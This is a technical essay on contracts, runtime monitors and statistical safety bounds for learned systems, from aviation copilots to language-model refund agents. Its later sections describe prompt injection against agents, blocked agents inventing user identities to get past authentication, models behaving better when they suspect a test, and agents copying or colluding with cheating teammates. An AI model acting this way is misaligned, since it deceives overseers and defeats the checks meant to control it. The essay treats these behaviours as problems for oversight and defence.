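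That improvement makes the safety layer depend on an unverified component. If the learned system misjudges the lane and misses an obstacle, the safety layer may dismiss the obstacle too. Bansal and colleagues prove that the risk in this case is at least as high as with the basic layer, though no higher than without a safety layer. They exclude the case from the guarantee, arguing that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. The argument is reasonable, but one learned system detects both lanes and obstacles using the same sensors, so low sun or heavy rain might well cause both errors together. The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles don't move.

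A better backup can reduce the number of interventions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the unverified controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can estimate the region from which the backup recovers. If the estimate is too small, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The paper's system has several verified backups and adapts the region to the situation, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

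### Handing control to a person

When a monitor detects a problem, the obvious fallback is often to call the pilot. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu describes a guard that examines the internal activity of the TaxiNet network. After a set number of failed checks, the system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

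This fallback adds the premise that the pilot takes over within a certain time and steers correctly. That is a human contract, so it remains an assumption, and it requires the pilot to act at the most dangerous moment. With the error probabilities for TaxiNet, the pilot would have to take over within ten estimates about half the time, so takeovers would be frequent.

It helps to make the system safe before involving the person. Nesti and colleagues also built a small rover that a neural network drives along corridors. If an obstacle gets too close, the rover stops by itself, and the network cannot drive it again until a human operator acknowledges the stop. Safety then depends on the brakes and the laser scanner, and the operator's contract matters only for restarting the rover.

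A taxiing aircraft can use the same arrangement as long as it doesn't stop on an active runway. An air taxi in flight can't simply stop, but it might hover or circle until the pilot responds, which could extend the deadline from seconds to minutes. Unless the aircraft can also land safely by itself, the proof has to assume that the pilot responds before the fuel runs out.

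## Replacing proof with a measured probability

Where no monitor can keep the team safe, engineers can still run the learned agent many times and count how often it satisfies its contract. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns this count into a probability and combines it with proofs about the rest of the system.

The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract: tests in simulation, proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean, and assumptions the engineer supplies. Each gives a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, and a confidence c in that bound. A confidence of 99.9% means that if engineers repeated the procedure many times with fresh tests, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be correct. A checked proof gives p = 1.

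### How many tests a bound takes

Suppose an agent keeps its contract in any one test with an unknown probability q. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability qⁿ. If q is below (1 − c)^(1/n), the chance of a clean record is less than 1 − c. After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore report

p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

and will be wrong at most a fraction 1 − c of the time. At 99.9% confidence, this gives:

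| Tests, all passed | Contract holds with probability at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.93% |
| 7 billion | 99.9999999% |

ScenicProver uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the same formula when no tests fail but also works when some do. One failure in 1,000 tests lowers the bound from 99.3% to 99.1%.

Raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of tests needed, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Showing with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one run in a billion fails takes about 7 billion runs without a failure. In one of the paper's case studies, a simulation took about 16 seconds, so 7 billion of them would take the same computer some 3,600 years.

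The bound also applies only to runs as long as the ones in the test. If each of the 1,000 clean runs lasted a minute, 99.3% is the bound for one minute. For an hour it falls to 66%, even if each minute is independent of the others.

### Adding up the contracts

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail in the same run and their failure rates add up. Ten contracts that each hold with 99% probability therefore all hold together with at least 90% probability. The confidences multiply, so ten contracts at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of about 99%.

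The rule is conservative, but only slightly so when failures are rare. If the ten contracts failed independently, the result would be 90.4% instead of 90%. For the robot handover, where Webster and colleagues multiplied four success rates to get 88.0%, adding up the failure rates gives 87.6% without assuming independence. The main difficulty is the number of tests required. For a team of ten tested components to reach 99.9%, each needs 99.99%, which takes about 69,000 tests per component without a failure.

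Proved contracts don't lower the sum, because their p is 1. The team proof doesn't lower it either, because if the members' contracts together imply the team property, the property holds at least as often as all the contracts hold at the same time.

For the air taxi, suppose a neural network raises the alerts and makes no mistake in 1,000 simulated flights with one alert each, pilots answer the alert on all 100 flights in a simulator study, and engineers have proved everything else. These results give lower bounds of 99.3% for the network and 93.3% for the pilots, so the team property holds on at least 99.3 + 93.3 − 100 = 92.6% of such flights. More tests of the network could raise this to 93.3% at most, which is the bound for the pilots. The simulator study gives the human contract some support, although 100 answers from a handful of pilots are not 100 independent samples.

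### An emergency brake

In the paper's main case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a filter passes on the middle value. If that value is too small for the car's speed, a safety filter triggers full braking.

| Part | What its contract guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
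| Laser | error of at most 0.1 m in weather without rain or snow | assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
| Camera | nothing | none |
| Median filter | passes on the middle value | proved in Lean |
| Speedometer | correct speed | assumed |
| Safety filter | full braking if the measured distance is too small | proved in Lean |
| Brakes | full braking slows the car by a set amount | assumed at 99%, with 99.9% confidence |
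| All three sensors and the filter, in other conditions | error of at most 0.1 m | tested in simulation |

A further Lean proof shows that these contracts together keep the car at its distance.

The camera needs no contract when the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the truth, because the middle of the three readings must then be too, whatever the camera reports. The radar and laser manufacturers' guarantees both apply in 35% of the simulated scenes, so only the other 65% need tests.

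Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge to take advantage of this. A weak merge relies only on the contract that applies, while other ways of combining two contracts on one component rely on both. The tool draws a random scene and checks the weather and the width of the car in front. If both guarantees apply, it counts the scene as a pass. Otherwise it runs the simulation. This works because the weather and width are known before the run begins. It wouldn't work for a condition that can change during the run, such as whether a pilot is busy.

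The researchers compared eight hours of testing with and without this shortcut:

| | Every scene simulated | Scenes with both guarantees skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulations | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Passes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Bound for the distance readings | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Bound for the whole car, with brakes at 99% | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Both results for the whole car have a confidence of 99.8%. Vin and colleagues report that the shortcut gave a better bound in 15 minutes than simulating every scene did in eight hours.

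They call the weaker result monolithic testing, but their appendix shows that it uses the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. Only the perception system is tested as a whole. Testing whether the car keeps its distance might give a higher figure than either method, because in both a reading that is off by 0.2 metres counts as a failure even if the car stops in good time. The comparison therefore shows the value of the shortcut, but not that a compositional argument beats testing the whole car.

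The second case study has a fairer baseline. A drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor. Eight hours of testing the whole drone gave 1,752 clean runs and a bound of 99.61%. With the shortcut, 1,738 clean runs and 1,980 skipped scenes gave a bound of 99.81%. This gain would disappear if the assumed guarantees failed in just 0.4% of the skipped scenes.

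### Failures that the guarantees rule out

The braking figures are inconsistent. The researchers found failures in 6.1% of runs when they simulated every scene and 5.4% when they simulated only the difficult ones. If the skipped scenes had no failures, the rate over all scenes should have been about 3.5%, because difficult scenes made up about 65% of the total.

The numbers agree only if the simulated car failed in roughly 7% of the scenes where both guarantees apply, which is far too many to be chance. Vin and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. But if the simulated radar or laser breaks its guarantee, the bound of 94.59% isn't valid even for the simulated car, while 91.55% still is. The larger number of counted scenes accounts for only about half a percentage point of the improvement, so most of it is in doubt.

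Mixing assumptions with tests is dangerous because the shortcut skips the scenes that would reveal a false assumption. Simulating a few hundred of those scenes anyway would be a safeguard that takes little compute.

### Proofs by hand and proofs in minutes

Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the brake by hand. For the drone, a case of similar complexity, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. This doesn't require trusting the agent, because ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract and Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

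That removes much of the work of writing proofs, which has long been a reason to test instead. It doesn't shorten the eight hours of simulation or provide evidence for the assumed guarantees. People also still have to write contracts that mean what they intend. For instance, the published contract for the median filter compares one pair of sensors twice and omits another pair. For readings of 10, 50 and 10 metres, the printed formula gives 50, but the median is 10. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the Lean proof is correct and shows that the filter computes something other than the median.

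### What the tests have to be like

The formulas for p assume independent samples. ScenicProver draws each scene independently and fixes the number of tests in advance. If engineers instead stop testing as soon as the results look good enough, they will tend to stop after a lucky streak, and their bound will be too high.

The test scenes must also resemble the conditions of use. TaxiNet is 91% accurate in bright light and 54% accurate in the dark, so a test set with one dark image in ten would give an accuracy of 87%, but an airline that taxis in the dark half the time would get about 73%. Running more tests from the same set would not reveal this gap. A language model adds a further difficulty if its behavior changes when it detects that it is being tested.

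The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that some of this can't be checked before deployment, because nobody can sample the new situations a system will meet. It also points out that learning methods favour common cases over rare ones, and an average over all the tests can hide weaker performance on the rare cases, so it helps to calculate separate bounds. In the braking study, the tests support a bound of 93.34% for the difficult scenes alone. If the sensor guarantees are true, a manufacturer who expects both to apply on only 10% of journeys can recalculate the bound for the distance readings as 10% + 0.9 × 93.34% = 94.0%.

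ScenicProver multiplies confidences on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is false if the same simulations support two contracts. This matters little, because adding the chances of error doesn't require independence and gives almost the same result. Two contracts at 99.9% confidence still give a combined confidence of 99.8%. A shared mistake is more serious because neither calculation accounts for it. If one faulty simulator produced all the evidence, every bound could be wrong at once. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification.

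Vin and colleagues prove their bounds for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. This gap is wide in the case studies. The camera is supposed to be a machine-learning component, but the simulation models its output as the true distance plus a little random noise. A real network may repeat the same mistake throughout a journey. The studies demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about any neural network.

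The bound applies only to the version of the agent that the engineers tested. If a component is retrained, its earlier tests no longer apply, but proofs and tests of unchanged components still hold. For the brake, a new camera network would mean repeating the eight hours of simulation, but the argument that covers good conditions would still hold because it doesn't involve the camera. The drone study benefits less because its tests simulate the whole drone, so a change to any part makes them out of date.

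### Training a team to meet its contracts

Contracts with probabilities can also guide training. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, November 2026) divides a team's task into events and gives each one a contract. The contract specifies a time limit, a required probability of success and how the team chooses its next event. Any agent that meets the contract can do the work.

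The example is a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook, moving like chess pieces, must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The training algorithm assigns an agent to each event, trains it, measures its success rate, and then recomputes the assignments and the required probabilities. It first assigned the king a yellow plate, which the king reached only 1% of the time. It then moved the team to a different route and later gave some of the king's tasks to the knight.

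Klukas and Neary prove that if every agent meets its own contracts, the team meets the combined contract. The proof is short because it makes two strong assumptions: the team works on one event at a time, and agents that aren't involved stay idle without affecting the others. A pilot and copilot don't work this way, since the pilot keeps flying while the copilot checks the sensors.

On three other grid-based tasks, all the trained teams succeeded in every final test. Three competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Part of that difference may come from the learning algorithms, since those methods trained neural networks and the new method filled in tables.

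The measured success rates are weaker than the theorem requires. A contract demands a minimum probability of success from every possible starting position, but the researchers estimated an average over 128 attempts, and they acknowledge that these estimates are "not certified". Even 128 successes out of 128 support a success probability of only 94.7% at 99.9% confidence, whereas the maze contracts required at least 97%. The final route has six events, and six contracts at 94.7% support only about 68% for the team. Each team on the other tasks had 50 final tests, and 50 successes would support 87%. The published results don't yet apply the theorem properly, but more tests would make that possible and would be easy to run in environments this small.

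### What aviation standards accept

Aviation authorities assign software a level according to the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires more verification work at the higher levels. Under its formal methods supplement, DO-333, developers can use a proof to meet some objectives that would otherwise take reviews or tests. The method must be sound, the developers must justify their assumptions, and some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. Engineers who wanted credit for the proofs about the rule-based copilot would therefore have to justify the translator from Soar and the model of the aircraft.

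These standards fit neural networks badly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that developers can't trace a network's weights back to written requirements. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a single input can exercise the whole network.

In their new guidance, regulators ask for measured performance instead of proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to quantify how well a network will perform on new data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants the expected error and the statistical confidence for the network as deployed. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe run-time monitors and formal analysis of networks as methods that EASA is still exploring. The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for one small network,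 which performs the level D function of suggesting a cruising altitude to the pilot.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, up to level C. The air-taxi copilot that learned its alerts by reinforcement would fall outside it, even with learning switched off. The human contract would also fall outside it, because human factors are out of scope.

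The limit at level C reflects a lack of experience and of agreed methods, but the amount of testing required also supports it. For large aircraft, the usual limits are one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Demonstrating these by testing alone, at 99.9% confidence, would take about 690,000, 69 million and 6.9 billion hours without a failure.

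The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. At the start of December, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released broader draft technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, "advanced automation" and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI probably includes agents with hand-written rules, so the original air-taxi copilot may need to satisfy the AI guidance as well as the ordinary software standards.

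## Contracts for language-model agents

A language model that acts through software tools is harder to predict than a distance sensor, but it can change the outside world only by sending requests that an ordinary program can read. Engineers can therefore prove things about its actions that they can't prove about the model itself.

A shop might let a language-model agent handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages and sends a payment program tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund $30 on order 1001". The agent may refund up to a total of $42 per order, and a person has to approve anything above that.

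Engineers could attach a contract to the agent's calls, so that a monitor stops any call that would take the total above $42 without approval. They could attach it to the payment tool and prove that the tool never exceeds that limit without approval, whatever the agent requests. Or they could attach it to measured behaviour, such as how often the agent asks for approval when it should. Contracts on calls and tools don't depend on how the model makes decisions, but they control only what a tool can do. If the shop also wants the agent to explain its refusals honestly, it has to rely on measurement.

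### A monitor on the calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a run-time monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. ContrAgent treats the agent's calls as a trace. A contract is a pair of temporal-logic formulas about that trace, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. Each call goes through the same steps:

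1. The agent proposes a call.
2. ContrAgent evaluates a fixed set of simple tests, such as whether the call is a refund and what the total would be. No language model takes part.
3. The results move two finite automata, one for each formula, to their next states.
4. If the call would permanently violate the contract, ContrAgent blocks it, deletes it from the trace and tells the agent why. Otherwise the tool runs.

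An obvious contract for the refund agent is "no refund takes the total above $42 before an approval arrives, and if no approval arrives, no refund ever does". The table shows one conversation under this contract, step by step.

| Proposed call | Total if paid | Approved total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund $30 | $30 | none | runs |
| refund $30 | $60 | none | blocked |
| request approval for a total of $60 | – | $60 | runs |
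| refund $30 | $60 | $60 | runs |
| refund $30 | $90 | $60 | runs |

The last refund shouldn't have run, because nobody approved $90. The formula allows it because "until" restricts nothing after the approval arrives. The air-taxi copilot's property about changing sensors had the same gap. To close it, the monitor has to store the approved total and compare every later refund with it.

The example refund contract from Xiao and colleagues requires an earlier approval for every refund and caps each refund at $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even after approval. But the contract doesn't limit the total, so an agent with one approval could pay out $80 in two refunds of $40. It also requires an approval to arrive at some point. A conversation in which the customer only asks about opening hours would therefore count as a violation when it ends.

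ContrAgent can also check some liveness properties, because conversations end. The property "a confirmation eventually follows every refund" remains undecided while the conversation continues. At the end, the monitor reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it.

The approval has to come from a source the agent can't write to, such as the result of a separate approval tool. ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports these events faithfully. We still have to assume that the person thought about the request before approving it, as we do for the pilot.

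### What the monitor caught

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and hotels. The organization's written procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
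| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor that stops bad calls can't make the model generate good ones.

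The same contracts did worse on recorded conversations. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe traces across 23 models, but only 55% of 95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover, not to errors in the tests of individual calls. The recorded agents had probably read the procedure, which would make their remaining violations subtler. Even so, 98% is too high an estimate of the share of violations the contracts can recognise.

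The researchers also replayed prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Their contract blocks a call if its target (such as a bank account) came from untrusted text and isn't on a list of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. This result somewhat overstates how well the monitor would work in practice, because the list came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. In 82% of the attacks the monitor missed, the agent made no malicious call, and some of these attacks only changed the agent's reply.

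### Agents that look for another route

A replayed conversation can't show what the agent would have done after a monitor blocked one of its actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which measured this on customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. The study's monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After being blocked, agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks or found other unsafe ways to finish the task.

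For the refund agent, the equivalent would be an invented approval number. A monitor would catch this by looking for the number among the approval tool's own results, but not by only checking whether the approval field is filled in.

Blocking doesn't always reduce task completion this much. ContrAgent left completion almost unchanged on SOPBench. Agent-C, another monitor in the review, raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call instead of only rejecting the forbidden one.

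Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a standard scale of certainty. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", and none received the highest. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow areas, so new studies could easily change the figures. The τ-Bench result comes from a single study. When the researchers repeated the review's search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that they had missed the first time.

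### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

ContrAgent can use a language model to draft contracts from a policy document, and people then review a translation back into English. Dantas and colleagues consider such drafting the main bottleneck in the field. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Its output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8%. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%.

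These percentages are a poor guide to how well current models write safety rules, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the test used planning problems. But better models don't remove the underlying difficulty, because a checker for the formal language can't detect a valid formula that means something other than what was intended. For example, the "until" contract for refunds is valid and reads like the shop's policy in English, but it still lets through the fifth call in the table.

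Reviewers are more likely to notice such an error in a trace than in a formula. Before deploying the agent, they can write a few conversations that the contract should reject, such as one approval followed by two large refunds, and run them through the automaton. The copilot researchers needed the same precaution with nuXmv, where a faulty model made every property pass.

### Proofs about the tools

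*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove formally that each tool call keeps the contract. The agent runs in a sandbox, where it can act only by asking a program called the Airlock to run a tool, and it must send the proof with the request. The Airlock itself determines what the proof must establish, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may be hard, but the agent can use any automated prover, since the Airlock relies only on its own check of the proof.

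In the refund example, the Airlock would keep a record s of every payment instruction on the order. The contract's condition C(s) is that the recorded total is at most $42, or at most the approved total if that is higher. Each tool comes with a model D(i, s, s′), which gives the records s′ that may exist at any moment during a call with input i, starting from s. The agent has to prove two things for every record s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

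- The model allows at least one s′.
- Every s′ that the model allows satisfies C.

Without the first requirement, a call outside the model would pass vacuously.

Suppose a $30 refund times out and the agent tries to send it again. The payment provider may still pay the first refund, so the first instruction stays on the record. A second $30 would bring the recorded total to $60, which exceeds $42, so the statement is false and no proof exists. The agent has to ask for approval, after which the proof is simple arithmetic. A rule that counted only confirmed payments would have allowed the second refund, and the customer might have received $60.

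The proof concerns the record and the model, so it needs a connection to the real payment system. Ciliberto and colleagues state this connection as two conditions. Coverage means that the model includes everything a call can really do to the record. If E(i, s, s′) says that a call can actually reach s′, then for every call the model allows:

E(i, s, s′) implies D(i, s, s′)

Fidelity means that the record keeps describing the world. Let ρ(w, s) say that the record s is a valid description of the world w. If an allowed call can take the world and the record from (w, s) to (w′, s′), then:

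ρ(w, s) implies ρ(w′, s′)

This must hold throughout the call. The record must also be a valid description when the contract starts.

For refunds, ρ could mean that every payment the provider might make is on the record at its full amount. Suppose the payment software responds to a time-out by automatically recording and sending another instruction. If the model allows only one instruction per call, coverage fails, and the record can reach $60 although the proof included only one $30 instruction. If the provider instead pays one instruction twice, fidelity fails, because the customer has $60 but the record shows $30.

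Engineers also have to show that the contract is adequate, meaning that if a record satisfies C and describes the world, then the world is safe. The contract here is adequate because the money paid is at most the recorded total, which is at most the limit.

Because the agent is isolated, engineers can establish coverage and fidelity once, without the agent, and reuse the result for any agent. The agent has no payment password and no access to the Airlock's files, and it can influence a running tool only through the input of its call. Anything that can happen during a call with the agent present could therefore also happen with no agent running. If the agent had the payment password, it could send refunds that never reach the record, and fidelity would fail.

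Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the contract holds from start to finish for every agent, including malicious ones, and every sequence of requests. The proofs have been checked in Lean. The theorem also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that the Airlock's own actions between calls keep the contract. None of these assumptions concerns the language model. Engineers treat the model like the non-deterministic pilot, who may do anything the interface allows.

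### Outside the guarantee

The contract covers only totals and approvals, so an agent could refund $42 to a customer who is owed nothing and still satisfy it. The proof applies only to the requirements the parties wrote down, and they may have omitted some.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a deserving customer is ever paid, because the agent may fail to find a proof or the provider may be offline. Ciliberto and colleagues can guarantee that a contract starts closing by a deadline, since that is a safety property, but not that the agent finishes its work.

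Some refunds depend on a judgement, such as whether a photograph shows a broken cup. The parties can agree in advance to treat the recorded answer of an appointed expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, as the truth. The proof then shows only that the expert's recorded answer was "broken", so a customer with a faked photograph may still get a refund.

Private information can also leak without a tool call. If another company runs the language model, that company receives everything the agent reads, so the shop has to decide whether to let the company see customers' data.

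Much of the remaining evidence has to come from others. The payment provider must honour the terms of each instruction, and whoever hosts the Airlock must keep the agent isolated. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who answers for each assumption. They haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time, or what this costs. For a simple refund limit, ContrAgent with a well-written total might block the same calls with much less effort. Proofs are more useful when the effects of a call are too complicated for a fixed rule.

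### Measured behaviour in three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts that hold with a measured probability. They divide safety into three layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot, but a refund agent can follow roughly the same pattern:

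| Layer | What it checks for the robot | A counterpart for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan follow the instructions and the rules? | Does the proposed refund follow the shop's policy? |
| Operational | Is the robot in conditions it has approval to work in? | Is the order still open and the approval still valid? |
| Functional | Does the robot move safely? | Does the payment go through as planned? |

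Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Timing matters for refunds because an approval at ten o'clock doesn't show that the order is still unpaid at eleven. The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds because, under that argument, a single program that made the checks at three different times would count as three layers with hidden boundaries.

Bensalem and colleagues report no experiment, but illustrate the calculation with assumed success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the whole system succeeds at least 77.0% of the time. They then assume that the operational layer succeeds 94% of the time once a plan has passed the user layer, and the functional layer 96% of the time once both earlier checks have succeeded. The system's success rate is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, which would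 be exact if the three rates were known. The example shows why testing later layers on realistic plans that have passed the earlier layers can give a better result.

However, one of their formulas is wrong. It adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together to the 77.0%, which gives 83.0%, and they present this as another lower bound. Their exact calculation from the same numbers gives 82.6%, and a lower bound can't exceed the exact value. The formula gives an upper bound because it omits a correction for runs in which all three layers fail. An engineer who used it to certify a system would overstate the system's safety.

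Bensalem and colleagues also warn that standard statistics don't apply to the steps of a conversation, because each step depends on what came before. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by counting whole conversations instead of steps, and starting each one fresh with the same model. The problem returns if the agent remembers earlier customers or learns from them.

The result also depends on what engineers measure. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score recorded conversations from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, which normally checks only whether the final database is correct. Claude 3.7 passed that check in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When the researchers also required it to follow the procedure, the figure fell to 0% in every area. Most of the drop came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same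 turn. Without that rule, the figures for the three areas were 59%, 26% and 19%. A shop might not care about that rule, but it would care if a correct refund went out before it was approved, which a check of the final database wouldn't reveal either.

### When the model suspects a test

Measured contracts rely on the agent behaving in use as it did in the tests. Dantas and colleagues point out that most of the studies they reviewed tested agents on fixed or sandboxed tasks, whereas real use is open-ended. A language model might detect this difference and behave better when a task looks like a test.

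Suppose two versions of the refund agent never exceed the limit when they suspect a test, but exceed it in 5% of conversations they take to be real. The older version suspects 20% of the test conversations, so it fails 4% of them. The newer version suspects 80%, so it fails only 1%. The measured failure rate has fallen, but both versions are equally dangerous with customers they take to be real. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would still be misleading.

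A newer version that fails less often in tests may be safer, or it may only be recognising tests more often, and the lower failure rate alone doesn't show which.

Engineers could discard the conversations in which the model mentions a test. If 300 out of 1,000 clean conversations contain such a remark, discarding them lowers the bound only from 99.3% to 99.0%, at 99.9% confidence. However, a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the conversations it finds convincing may be the easy ones.

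### Two refund agents and one limit

A busy shop might run hundreds of agents, but Ciliberto and colleagues prove their theorem for one agent under one contract, Bensalem and colleagues restrict their architecture to one agent, and Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work.

Even exact contracts on each agent's calls may not guarantee a property of the whole team. Suppose two refund agents each have a monitor that checks the payments in its own conversations against a $42 limit. A customer contacts both agents about the same order, and each pays $40. Both agents stay below the limit, but the customer receives $80 that nobody approved. The two contracts don't guarantee that the team's total stays below $42, because neither covers what the other agent has paid.

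A shared record of payments solves this if each monitor checks the total and reserves the money in a single step. Otherwise, both monitors could read a total of $0 before either adds its $40. The Airlock runs one tool call at a time, which would prevent this overlap between calls through the same Airlock.

Dantas and colleagues point out that checking agents individually can't reveal collusion, failures that spread, or misplaced trust between agents. Checking them together brings back state explosion, and the verified systems in their review handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. Two agents that make 20 calls each can interleave them in about 138 billion orders, and three agents in about 6 × 10²⁶. A checker can avoid most of this work if the property being checked depends only on the total paid and the total approved, but not if the agents also influence each other through free text.

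Bensalem and colleagues warn that messages between agents can corrupt an agent's reasoning even if none of them is openly malicious. An agent may trust a faulty instruction from another, or draw a false conclusion from facts that others selected to mislead it. Their user layer can't detect this because it checks a plan against one person's wishes and doesn't certify messages between agents. They suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. This added layer might still not stop a refund agent from copying a teammate that cheats and gets away with it.

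Some calculations from tests of single agents remain valid despite such influence. Suppose each of ten agents cheats in at most 1% of jobs as long as no teammate has cheated. If any agent cheats, one must cheat first, and each agent is first in at most 1% of jobs, so the chance that anyone cheats is at most 10%. The same reasoning applies to a pilot and copilot who each rely on the other's earlier behaviour, because every assumption holds until the first violation.

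But the calculation fails when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a refund goes out only if two agents agree, and each, acting alone, cheats in 1% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would cheat in one case in 10,000. If the second agent sees the first one cheat and goes along with it 90% of the time, both cheat in 90 cases in 10,000, so the second check adds almost no protection.

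The larger the team, the more likely it is that at least one agent will cheat unprompted. If 500 agents each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, this would happen 99.3% of the time. A contract that assumes honest teammates would then almost never apply to the whole team.

A monitor that blocks an excessive refund protects the shop's money, but other agents that can read about the attempt may still copy it where there is no monitor. Tests of a single agent should therefore include teammates that cheat, both successfully and unsuccessfully. Such tests aren't necessary for the limit on a shared payment record, because an agent that has learned to cheat can still only send requests.
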